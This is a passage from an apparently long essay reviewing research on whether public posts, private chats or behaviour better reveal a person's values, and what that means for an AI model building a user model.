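Averages also hide differences between users, because some people may present themselves much as they are while others invent a character. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (Bailey, Matz and colleagues, 2020) tried to place individual users on a scale from authentic to idealized. It used data from 10,560 people who had taken personality tests through myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. Statistical models had predicted these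 users' Big Five scores from the pages they liked or the words in their status updates. The researchers treated the distance between a user's predicted scores and self-ratings as a measure of inauthenticity.

Bailey and colleagues put all the scores on a common scale, on which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They squared the gap on each trait, added the five squares, and took the square root. If the manager rated herself average on all five traits, and her likes suggested an extraversion score of 1.5 and average scores on the other four, her distance would be 1.5. Users' distances varied widely, from what the researchers describe as highly authentic self-expression to considerable self-idealization.

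They count any gap between self-ratings and predictions as self-idealization, but the models also make mistakes. Predictions from likes correlated with self-ratings at 0.56 on average, and predictions from status updates at 0.41. On a common scale, a correlation of r gives an average squared gap of 2(1 − r) for each trait. Over five traits, the typical distance is √(10 × 0.44), or 2.1, for likes, and 2.4 for status updates. Pairing people's self-ratings with predictions for random strangers would give 3.2. The typical distances would be the same if nobody in the sample had idealized anything and the models were just this inaccurate.

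The models had also learned from other people's self-ratings which likes and words went with which answers. An extravert with unusual tastes could therefore get a poor authenticity score for being unlike other extraverts. If extraverts in general exaggerated their social lives on Facebook, the models would have learned to allow for it. This gives a trained model an advantage over a stranger looking through a profile, but it also means that the measure misses any idealization that most users share.

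Users who were more authentic by this measure were slightly more satisfied with their lives. The standardized effect was 0.11 for likes, falling to 0.05 after adjustment for personality. In a further analysis, Bailey and colleagues found lower well-being among self-enhancing people, defined as those who rated themselves more favourably than their Facebook behaviour suggested. These people presented themselves more favourably in the questionnaire than in their posts, so the result does not suggest that idealized feeds go with unhappiness.

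An experiment in the same paper avoids the prediction problem. Ninety students spent one week trying to post authentically and another trying to post in an idealized way, in random order. They reported better moods after the authentic week, but no greater life satisfaction. After the first week, the two groups rated their authenticity on social media almost identically, averaging 5.56 and 5.55 out of 7. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people are used to posting both ways and may not have changed their behaviour much. The students may also not have thought of showing their best side as inauthentic. If so, an assistant would learn very little by asking users whether their posts are genuine.

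### Values in private essays and public posts

All of this research concerns traits and similar characteristics. The best-known evidence that free writing reveals values is *Values in Words* (2015), by Boyd, Wilson and colleagues. They asked 767 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write for at least six minutes about the values that guided their lives. Participants also wrote about everything they had done in the past seven days and filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, in which people rate 57 possible guiding principles and are scored on Schwartz's ten values.

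Software identified themes by finding words that tended to occur together. It found 16 themes in the essays on values, such as honesty, religious faith and family, and 27 in the essays on behaviour, such as chores, gaming and looking after pets. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it. The researchers then checked which measures of values were related to which kinds of behaviour, counting a link if one explained at least 1% of the variation in the other. The themes in the values essays were linked to 14 of the 27 kinds of behaviour, and the questionnaire to 6.

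The essays therefore did better than the questionnaire, but most of the links were small, and the comparison favoured the essays in some ways. The essays had 16 themes against the questionnaire's 10 scores, which gave them more chances to produce a link, although luck alone should have produced only two or three of this size. A bigger problem is that nobody observed what participants did during the week. Participants described both their values and their behaviour in their own words, often in the same sitting, and someone who likes writing about their children will mention them in both essays. The words "child", "work" and "friend" each belonged to both a values theme and a behaviour theme.

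The participants also wrote these essays for researchers, not followers. They were answering a direct question about what mattered to them, with no likes to earn and no head of department to worry about. The result is a good reason for an assistant to ask its user to write a few paragraphs about their values in private, but it provides little support for inferring those values from a feed.

Boyd and colleagues then examined public writing, using status updates from 130,828 users of the myPersonality app. They counted the value words from the essays in these updates and compared the counts with the posts' themes, such as sport, cooking and exams. This time they removed words that appeared in both the value words and the themes. The value words again had far more links with these themes than the questionnaire did, among the 1,260 users who had taken it.

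But this analysis measured both values and behaviour from the same posts. If the manager writes about success and also posts about promotions, the two will match whether or not she cares much about her career in private. The analysis shows that people's posts are consistent with one another, but Goffman would also expect this of a competent performance.

Value words matched questionnaire scores less closely on Facebook than in the essays. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the values on Schwartz's list may matter less in everyday life than researchers have assumed. It could equally be that people don't express some of their values in front of a mixed audience. Deciding between these explanations would require records of behaviour outside Facebook, such as what people bought or how they spent their time.

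### Hostility online and face to face

Research on political arguments has compared how people behave online and elsewhere. Many people believe that anonymity and distance turn otherwise pleasant people into bullies on the internet. If so, an assistant that learned from someone's posts would learn about behaviour that the person rarely shows offline. Bor and Petersen (2021) tested this idea in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, using eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark.

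Americans and Danes both rated online political discussions as more hostile than face-to-face ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings were 0.57 online and 0.38 face-to-face for Americans, and 0.65 and 0.34 for Danes. Yet when participants reported how often they themselves made offensive or threatening comments, the online and offline averages were nearly the same. The same people were responsible in both settings, and Bor and Petersen's appendix gives correlations between online and offline hostility of 0.89, 0.87, 0.80 and 0.84 across four surveys.

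Part of that agreement could have come from the many people who reported no hostility anywhere, so the researchers added milder behaviour to the fourth survey, such as making fun of political opponents. Only about a fifth of respondents then reported no hostile behaviour at all, and the correlation was still 0.84. People who were willing to take large risks for money or status were more hostile than others, and equally so in both settings.

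Bor and Petersen conclude that online discussions seem worse mainly because more people can see them. Danish participants reported witnessing attacks on strangers much more often online than offline, a difference of 0.21 on the same scale. The difference was only 0.07 for attacks on people they knew and 0.04 for attacks on themselves. A rude remark that five people would hear at a dinner party may reach thousands on a public page.

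These results fit reasonably well with the Twitter study by Brady and colleagues, in which doubling the feedback led to 2–3% more outrage the next day. Platforms can shift everyone's behaviour a little while the differences between people stay much the same. An assistant that read years of someone's furious political posts would probably be right to infer that the person argues fiercely offline too.

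The main weakness is that participants described their own behaviour, answering nearly identical questions about online and face-to-face settings. Someone who sees themselves as blunt may give similar answers to both without recalling particular arguments. Bor and Petersen checked only the online answers against behaviour. People who reported more hostility online wrote somewhat more hostile comments on a mock Facebook post, and in separate research such people also posted more toxic tweets.

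The pattern holds well beyond the two original countries. In *Social media users experience more political hostility...*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries, and in every country the people who were hostile online were also hostile offline. That study also relied on self-reports, a limit Bor acknowledges in Dolan's (2026) article, *Social media users tend to face more political hostility...*. The article describes a follow-up experiment with a virtual dice game, which suggested that people were answering honestly about their own hostility.

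Government records avoid this problem because people can't edit them to make a good impression. In *The offline roots of online hostility*, Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen linked the tweets of Danish Twitter users to administrative records from their childhood and adult lives, and found that the records correlated with how hostile the tweets were. But the psychology news site PsyPost points out in its report on the study that such records miss personality traits that never led to a criminal record.

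Hostility is also an unusual thing to test, because few people would post insults to seem nicer than they are. The manager might post about her holidays and promotions to look good, and consistency in arguments doesn't show that she is equally consistent about those. The survey questions on hostility also covered everyone a person argues with, so someone who is vicious to strangers and gentle with family, both online and face to face, could get the same scores as someone who is moderately rude to everybody.

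## The view that people have different values in different company

On the third view, people express different values in different company, and no setting shows a truer self than the others. Someone who is gentle with family and vicious to strangers may be sincere in both. Koo and colleagues, whose Value Faces system infers values from private chats, call the values a person expresses within one relationship "demonstrated values". They don't treat any relationship's profile as more authentic than another.

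Suppose the sales manager writes to her head of department about targets and her next promotion, and to her sister about their mother's health and the colour of the kitchen. The performance view treats the messages to her sister as better evidence because they are private, but they are also written for a reader. She may play the dependable elder sibling and never mention that she would like another promotion. Even in the hotel kitchen that Goffman described, the staff were in each other's company. The argument is weaker for searches and purchases, which people usually make without a reader in mind.

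An assistant can go wrong by applying a profile from one setting in another, such as by helping a user write to her sister as if the two of them cared about promotion. It can also go wrong by merging settings. If her messages rate 4.6 out of 5 for achievement with her boss and 1.8 with her sister, the average is 3.2, which describes a mildly ambitious person unlike the one either of them knows. The average also depends on how much she writes to each, so if the assistant has three times as many messages to her boss, it rises to 3.9 even though she hasn't changed.

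Her Instagram feed is an awkward case because her boss, her sister and her old friends all read the same posts. On this view, the feed is another setting with its own demands, and an assistant should not treat it as a summary of her values in other settings.

### How Value Faces builds a profile

Value Faces splits each chat log at two-hour gaps, a compromise. In pilot tests, gaps of less than an hour often cut a single discussion into fragments too short to interpret, while gaps of more than four hours joined unrelated discussions. The exact figure matters little, since the profiles were almost identical when Koo and colleagues split three of their own logs at gaps ranging from half an hour to twelve hours.

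When the language model rates a conversation, a 1 means that the user rejected the value or acted against it, which is different from "no data". Gemma 3, the model the researchers chose, often confused the two. In tests on the researchers' own chats, 38% of its ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% for the larger GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 found no evidence either way in about seven out of ten of the conversations concerned. After the researchers explained the difference in the instructions, the number of 1s fell by about half.

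The model also gives each conversation an insight score from 0 to 100, for how much it reveals about the user's values in general, and a confidence score for the evidence on each value. The software combines them into a weight:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight / 100) × confidence / 100

The software calculates the profile's score for a value by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results, and dividing by the sum of the weights. It leaves out conversations with no data. Suppose two of the manager's conversations with her sister relate to benevolence, both with a confidence of 80. A long one about their mother's care has an insight score of 100 and a rating of 5, and a short one about a parcel has an insight score of 0 and a rating of 2. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.16, so the weighted average is 4.5, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

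The ratings roughly followed Schwartz's circle, with an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposite ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model was instructed to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and may have reproduced the circle from what it had learned about the theory in training.

### Testing the profiles on 18 people

Koo and colleagues recruited 18 people, who each supplied three to seven chat logs, for a total of 79. Their median age was 19.5, and all of them were attending or had attended university.

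The researchers first tested whether the ratings alone could identify which relationship a conversation came from. They set aside 30% of the conversations, averaged the ratings of the rest for each relationship, and matched each set-aside conversation to the most similar average. They matched 36.8% correctly, compared with 23.0% by chance, and did better than chance for 16 of the 18 people.

The profiles do differ between relationships, but most conversations were matched to the wrong one. Some of the correct matches may also have had little to do with values. One participant's chats with a speedrunning group, whose members compete to finish video games quickly, rated high for achievement because the group talked about speed. The model also read the other person's messages for context and could have attributed some of that person's priorities to the user. The researchers set conversations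 aside at random, so they could have matched a chat about an exam to one about the same exam the day before.

In the second test, before participants saw any profiles, they rated their agreement with up to ten statements that they showed more of a certain value towards one contact than another. Excluding neutral answers, participants chose the same direction as the system in 71.2% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also tended to agree more strongly when the system's ratings for the two contacts differed more. For each increase of one standard deviation in that difference, the odds of a higher answer on the five-point scale were 1.78 times as great.

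The researchers chose these statements from the largest differences the system had detected for each person, arguing that people are poor judges of subtle differences in how they come across. That is reasonable, but it means the 71.2% covers only the differences on which the system was most confident. Its accuracy on a typical difference is probably lower. Some of the agreement may also come from common knowledge about roles. Nearly anyone would say they emphasize achievement more with a boss than with a friend, and a system could get that right without learning anything about the individual.

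In interviews, participants pointed out what was missing from the chats. One rejected his low rating for universalism in chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally. Another phoned his father about anything important, so their chats showed little of the relationship. A third said he valued achievement much more than his messages suggested.

The study included no public posts, so it can't show how much the values a person expresses in their feed differ from those they express in any of their relationships. Participants also chose which chats to upload, and some held back sensitive ones, so the study may have missed larger differences between relationships.

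### The same people on different platforms

Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, compared public and private writing across email, blogs, forums, wikis and Twitter. Haber applied existing models that infer Big Five traits and Schwartz's values from how often a writer uses certain kinds of words. The results differed greatly between media. An openness score that was high for Twitter would have been near the bottom of the range for wikis, and the reverse was true for extraversion.

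But different groups of people wrote these samples. Enron employees wrote the emails, staff at another large company wrote the blogs, forums and wikis, and more than 260,000 followers of business and government accounts wrote the tweets. Haber wanted to compare the same individuals across media but found too few who had written enough in more than one. The differences could therefore reflect who uses each medium, what they discuss there, or how people usually write in it. Swearing, for example, was about 70 times as common on Twitter as in the business writing.

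The comparison therefore suggests a measurement problem and is no evidence that anyone's values change with their audience. An assistant that scored the manager's tweets and work documents with the same formula could report two different sets of values even if her values were the same in both. Haber recommends rescaling the scores for each medium before comparing them. The values model was also less consistent than the personality model across different samples of the same person's writing.

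*VIKI* (Treves, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 100 software developers on LinkedIn and X. All of them had linked to both accounts from GitHub, a site for sharing code. A language model rated their Big Five personality traits from each account. For 78% of the developers, the two ratings differed by at least one point on a five-point scale for at least one trait.

That figure probably overstates how much people change. When Treves and colleagues tried the model on Facebook users with known trait scores, its typical error was about 1.1 points. If its errors on LinkedIn and X were independent and only half that size, about two thirds of the developers would seem to change by a point or more on at least one of the five traits, even if none had changed. But random errors would not move everyone in the same direction, so they don't explain why average neuroticism was 1.79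 on LinkedIn and 2.91 on X. Either the developers showed more of their worries on X, or the model wrongly scored the usual tone of X as worry.

The researchers assume that people have "a single real persona" behind the ones they display, and one step in their method averages a user's scores across platforms. This can go wrong when someone writes differently on each platform. One of the developers wrote long, detailed job advertisements on LinkedIn and short remarks about the stock market and politics on X.

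| Trait | LinkedIn | X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.85 |
| Extraversion | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Neuroticism | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The average describes someone of moderate conscientiousness, which fits neither account. But a short remark about share prices is poor evidence of carelessness, so the 1.6 may be inaccurate for this person even on X.

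Some differences between platforms are plainly matters of etiquette. For *Wearing Many (Social) Hats*, Zhong, Chang and colleagues (2017) collected the profiles of 116,998 people who listed their social media accounts on one personal page. About 90% of LinkedIn pictures showed a single face, compared with fewer than 60% on Facebook and Instagram. Sunglasses appeared in 2.1% of pictures on LinkedIn and 7.3% on Facebook. An assistant that inferred a love of leisure from sunglasses, or a lack of it from a suit, would be learning the site's customs, not the person's values.

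### Parents in three forums

Comparing forums on one website removes some of these differences in format. Sepahpour-Fard, Quayle and colleagues (2023), in *Using word embeddings to analyse audience effects and individual differences*, studied parents on Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms. They collected comments from 2020 by people who had written in both a general parenting forum and a forum for either mothers or fathers. They inferred each user's gender from whether the user had written in the mothers' or the fathers' forum.

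The method places words on a kind of map, where words that appear in similar contexts are close together. The researchers inserted each user's name into the middle of that user's comments as another word, with a separate version of the name for each forum. A mother who often wrote about naps would be near "sleep" on the map. The researchers could measure how far apart the same person's positions were for different audiences.

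Mothers wrote more about food, sleep, potty training and medical care among other mothers than in the mixed forum. Fathers wrote more about births and their children's appearance among other fathers, and more about education and advice in the mixed forum. Both groups covered a wider range of subjects in the mixed forum. Mothers and fathers did not differ significantly in how much they changed between the two settings.

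The same people post in both forums, so the differences can't come simply from each forum attracting different users, as they could in Haber's comparison. But the differences are in topic, and a father who posts baby photographs in one forum and advice about schools in another may care about the same thing in both. Parents also choose where to post. Someone with a question about potty training may go to the mothers' forum because it is the best place to ask, which would produce the same pattern even if the audience didn't change what the person wanted to say. Both forums were public, so the study doesn't compare public with private behaviour.

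An assistant that had read only one of the forums would still get a lopsided picture. It might conclude that a father had no interest in his child's schooling, when he had discussed it elsewhere.

### The objection that values hold across situations

A more basic objection to the third view comes from the definition of a value. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share. One is that they "transcend specific actions and situations", which distinguishes a value from an attitude towards a particular thing. If the manager cares about achievement only in front of her boss, then on this definition achievement may not be one of her values, and Value Faces may have measured only how she behaves around her boss.

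The usual reply also comes from Schwartz, who says that a value influences action when it is both important to the person and relevant in the context. People can pursue opposing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. The manager may care about both achievement and benevolence, but act on achievement around her boss and benevolence around her sister.

*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), which Schwartz co-wrote, distinguishes "value traits", a person's lasting priorities, from "value states", how important a value is to them at a given moment. Value traits are values, not Big Five personality traits. The researchers sent 374 people in Poland seven prompts a day for a week, asking what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important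 each of nine values had been to them while they did it.

The researchers picked out the activities for which people had rated a value as unusually important. That value was hedonism in 49% of cases when people were watching television, achievement in 43% when they were preparing for school, and personal security in 44% when they were travelling by vehicle. Some of the questions were loosely worded. For example, the one for power asked about gaining "some advantage for yourself", and power came out as the leading value for sleep. The figures pool everyone's activities, so they don't show how much any one person varied, and they concern what people were doing more than whom they were with.

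Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, tested consistency more directly. They asked adolescents in Israel and Germany to rate how important self-direction, achievement, conformity and benevolence were to them as a family member, as a student and as an Israeli or German. Among 2,008 adolescents from the majority populations, ratings of the same value in different roles always correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany.

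Daniel and colleagues conclude that values are partly consistent and partly depend on context. The consistent part may be larger than their correlations suggest. Each score combined only three questions, and the scores' average reliability was 0.65, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything. Dividing the correlations by the reliability, a standard correction for noisy measures, raises them to roughly 0.65 and 0.8.

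Even a perfect correlation between settings would not show an assistant that a person's values are the same in both, because a correlation doesn't reflect a shift that everyone shares. All the adolescents could value conformity more at home than at school. An earlier study by Daniel and Knafo found such shifts, with people valuing achievement more as students and benevolence more as family members. An assistant planning the manager's month off has to weigh her ambition against her other values, rather than compare it with other managers' ambition. That balance can change with the setting even if her rank among other people stays the same.

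In one case the correlations were negative. Adolescents in Germany whose families had come from Turkey or the former Soviet Union also rated their values as members of those groups. Those who rated conformity as more important as group members tended to rate it as less important in the family, at school and as Germans. The same was true of self-direction, and the correlations ranged from −0.23 to −0.41. Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents saw conforming to their ethnic culture as an act of independence. An assistant that assumed those who valued conformity more in one of these roles also valued it more in the others would have got the direction wrong for many of them. Among Arab adolescents and Soviet immigrants in Israel, however, the same correlations were positive.

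People also differ in how much their values vary between contexts. *Value differentiation in adolescence* (Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues, 2012) found more of this variation among older adolescents than among younger ones, and more among immigrants than in the majority. A single profile might therefore serve some users tolerably well and others badly.

These results are compatible with both Schwartz's general ranking and demonstrated values. Koo and colleagues accept this, and say that their profiles are not estimates of a person's underlying values. But if a general ranking exists, an assistant that kept only separate profiles would miss it. A person's top priorities may be the safest to carry between settings. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that people's most important values are much more stable over time than their less important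 ones, and suggests that strong motivations should be harder for situations to thwart. However, values that are stable over time could still vary with company.

### The dispute over a true self

One participant in the Value Faces study reconciled the profiles herself. She thought the values that varied between her relationships described how she treated different people, and the ones that stayed the same described her. An assistant could apply this appealing definition of a true self by looking for the values that all the profiles share. But a value could also look constant because the model gives nearly everyone a similar rating for it, and the assistant would then mistake the model's default rating for part of her true self.

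Scholars still disagree about whether people have a true self. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott contrasted a spontaneous, creative true self with a false one that lacks those qualities. According to *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method*, psychological researchers are generally either sceptical or agnostic about whether a true self exists, although people of different cultures and personality types believe in it. Treves and colleagues assumed that everyone has one real persona, and Koo and colleagues refused to rank one profile above another, but their studies did not test these starting points.

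An assistant could ask the user which profile is really her. Her answer would matter, but it might not be neutral. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* describes how people tend to see their true selves as morally good. *Authenticity is more than self-enhancement* cites findings that people consider their good behaviour more authentic than their bad behaviour, and that they consider socially desirable behaviour authentic whether or not it fits how they see themselves. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* argues that inconsistency can look like inauthenticity in Western countries, so people there may also feel pressure to choose just one profile.

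The manager's month of leave is a hard case for the third view. If she asks for help with a message to her sister, the assistant can use what it knows about that relationship. But a month off isn't tied to any one relationship, and her profiles may suggest different ways to spend it. The view offers good reason not to average the profiles, but no rule for choosing between them. If the assistant asked her to choose, she might well pick the adventurous persona she presents in her feed.

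## The view that the chosen self is the one to serve

On the fourth view, what people choose to show can express who they want to be, while their private behaviour includes habits, lapses and compulsions they would be glad to lose. So if the manager did pick the adventurous persona, the assistant might have good reason to accept her choice. She may stay at home out of inertia and regret it every September, and an assistant that had learned from her evenings would plan another month at home.

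The view also gives the manager authority over what represents her. She decided what to post, but she never decided that her search history should represent her. An assistant that sets aside her public account of herself because of what she does at midnight claims to know her better than she does.

The view that an assistant should serve a person's chosen self is most persuasive when the assistant represents her to other people. If it drafts her professional biography, it should use the image she has chosen, whether or not that image matches how she lives outside work. It is less obvious that the assistant should use the same image to plan her month off.

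### One reader, three preferences

Suppose a teacher posts a photograph and a short review of every novel he finishes. He tells his assistant that he would like to read two books a month, but in a typical week he reads for two hours and watches short videos for fourteen. His stated preference is for reading, and his revealed preference, judged by his hours, is for videos. His endorsed preference is whatever he would stand by after thinking about how he spends those hours. He might decide to give up the videos, or he might decide that they are a decent rest after a day of teaching and that he reviews novels partly to impress his colleagues.

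If a man who posts about novels but usually watches videos asks an assistant to fill a free Sunday, it could queue up videos based on his habits or order a long novel based on his posts. If he wants to give up the videos, the novel is the better choice, even though his posts don't accurately describe how he lives. A user model can therefore be wrong about someone's behaviour and still lead to the right plan.

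Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) illustrates the complaint about revealed preferences with a diner where a customer orders an omelette and the waiter brings cake, because he saw the customer looking at it. The teacher's case is different because the customer gave an order, while the assistant has to guess from the teacher's photographs that he wants to read more. What he tells the assistant in private is better evidence, because he has no followers to impress there.

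### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of this kind of conflict in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is the desire that produces action, and a second-order volition is wanting a certain desire to be one's will.

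Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins anyway, the addict can meaningfully say that the force behind the action was not their own. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", doesn't care which desire wins. All three might take the drug equally often, so you couldn't tell them apart from a record of their drug use, and the teacher's fourteen hours are ambiguous in the same way.

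People can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. The teacher may like the idea of being someone who longs to read Proust without wanting to spend his evenings reading him.

A common objection is that people can have desires about their second-order desires too. The teacher might wish he preferred novels, and also wish he cared less about seeming cultured. Adding levels doesn't settle which wish is really his, and he may have picked up the highest one from his colleagues.

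### A user with two decision-makers

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a similar conflict mathematically in someone using an online platform. The platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest might want more, or might be hoping the host will move the bowl elsewhere.

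Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's actual ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness". If it does, the user carries on without deciding to. Otherwise, system 2 chooses whether to stay. System 2 is still interested after each item with probability q, and while it is, each item is worth v to it on average. Every item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user could have been doing instead.

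A session has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a part in which the user can't stop, which lasts p/(1 − p). The average length of a session and its net benefit to the user are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform. Suppose the teacher uses two video apps, with v = 3 and W = 1 for both.

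| App | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

His sessions average ten videos on both apps, but the first app benefits him four times as much. Neither company could tell this from session lengths. If the second company made its videos harder to stop watching, his sessions would grow to an average of 15 videos and the benefit to him would fall to zero. If they grew any longer, he would delete the app, so the company would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

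The main theorem applies to any range of content a platform might choose from. If the content that maximizes engagement is worse for users than something else on offer, then at least one of two things is true: it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. The researchers also prove that when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement is nearly as good for users as maximizing their benefit.

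Behaviour can therefore be a good guide in some areas and a bad one in others. Moreish content isn't always harmful, since content that is hard to put down can also be more valuable, as with a gripping novel. A platform can survey its users to find out which kind it has. If their satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform can also ask users how much they want to watch. The teacher would say about five videos for the second app, half of what he actually watches.

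The model supports half of the fourth view, that behaviour can mislead even a well-meaning company about what people want. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that system 2 is the real user. Their model also leaves out public posting, which can be as impulsive as watching. On a platform that rewards outrage, the teacher might post an angry reply late at night and regret it the next morning.

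### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared stated and revealed preferences on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

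Overall, readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its selection also contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents (0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so on politics their behaviour didn't match the preferences they stated.

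The differences in what people wanted were small. Users judged engagement ranking about as good as a simple list of recent tweets and thought it went wrong mainly on politics. That is a much milder failing than the diner's.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by choice, not just by reflex. They also note that the twenty tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents. Either way, an assistant that relied on what people say they want could shelter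 them from disagreement.

Participants gave their answers to researchers in private, so the study doesn't show that their public posts would give the same answer.

### Whether people become what they post

A couple who ran a hotel in Shetland gradually acquired the middle-class manners they had put on for their guests. Researchers use the term "identity shift" for a change in how people see themselves after presenting themselves in a certain way online. If posting has an effect like the one hosting had on the couple, a feed that exaggerates today could become accurate later, and an assistant that served the self shown there would be helping the person change.

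Gonzales and Hancock (2008), in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, ran the original experiment, in which 76 students answered four questions about their lives while trying to come across as either extraverted or introverted. Some wrote anonymously in a private document. Others wrote on a public blog and gave their name, age, hometown and student residence. All then privately rated how extraverted they really were, on a scale from 10 to 110.

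| Where they wrote | Acted introverted | Acted extraverted |
|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Private document | 80.6 | 71.4 |

Among students who wrote on the blog, those who had acted extraverted rated themselves 13 points higher on extraversion than those who had acted introverted. In the private groups, the difference was reversed but not statistically significant. Gonzales and Hancock concluded that people take on the traits they present, but only when they present them publicly.

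The measured difference was 13 points, but with about 19 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 26 points. Most of the effect of going public came from the students who acted introverted, who rated themselves 17 points lower after blogging than after writing privately. For those who acted extraverted, the difference was only 5 points and not statistically significant. The manager's feed makes her look outgoing, so the experiment offers little evidence that this kind of post would change her.

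Later studies have partly confirmed the result. In their 2022 review, *Self-transformation online through alternative presentations of self*, Walther and Lew found that many online experiments showed larger shifts after public presentations than after private ones. In an experiment by Walther, Carr and colleagues (2011), a single piece of feedback that confirmed the presentation made the shift larger. But Walther and Lew say that nobody has established why an audience matters. Researchers also disagree about whether people can grow into a character they have invented, or only into one that draws on their own experiences. If they need real experiences, embellished posts are less likely to come true. At least one virtual reality study didn't find the effect, as Dolan reports in *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (2020).

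People's self-ratings can shift towards a trait before they have presented themselves as having it. In *Registered Report* (2023), Ueda and Yamagata asked 422 people to write a self-introduction that would make them seem either extraverted or introverted, then measured their personality before they began writing. Participants' self-ratings had already moved towards the assigned trait since a first measurement 7 to 10 days earlier. The shift was larger for extraversion, the only one of the two traits that participants considered desirable.

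The psychologists' explanation is self-deception, in which people take the opportunity to see themselves in a flattering light. To test it, Ueda and Yamagata had 227 students prepare to present themselves as introverted (*Internalization of self-presentation may not generalize to socially undesirable traits*, 2026). This time the questionnaire described introversion in terms that the students considered undesirable, and their self-ratings hardly changed. In a smaller study, *Self-presentation of extraversion shifts all the Big Five personality traits* (2025), 89 students wrote introductions to make themselves seem extraverted. Afterwards they rated themselves more favourably on all five traits, by about a third of a standard deviation. Self-flattery is a plausible explanation, because trying to seem outgoing would not be expected to make people more conscientious, but some of the change could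 have come from answering the same questionnaire twice.

It seems fairly well established that trying to make a good impression can change how people rate themselves straight afterwards. The evidence that a public audience strengthens the effect is more mixed, and Gonzales and Hancock acknowledged that only longer studies could show whether the effect lasts. Even a temporary shift would be a problem for researchers who use questionnaires as their reference measure. If posting about adventures leads the manager to rate herself as more adventurous, her questionnaire will match her feed more closely even though her life hasn't changed.

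### Ideals that come from the audience

People also post ideals they don't hold, because their audience expects it. The economist Timur Kuran studied this in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definitions. Preference falsification is choosing to convey a preference to others (the public preference) that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure (the private preference).

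Suppose a woman has lost her faith but still posts scripture because her parents and her employer read her feed. Her private searches about leaving the church are probably closer to her considered view than anything she publishes. An assistant that served her posted self by scheduling church every Sunday would add to the pressure on her.

In Kuran's account, people weigh how much they care about the outcome, what their words will do for their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing the book, objects that Kuran largely took these three motives for granted, and considers the satisfaction of self-expression especially problematic. The account still helps explain why people so easily falsify their preferences on public questions. One person's stated opinion hardly affects national policy, so their reputation can easily matter more to them than the outcome.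 An assistant that acts on posts changes this, because a false post could determine how its writer spends their weekends.

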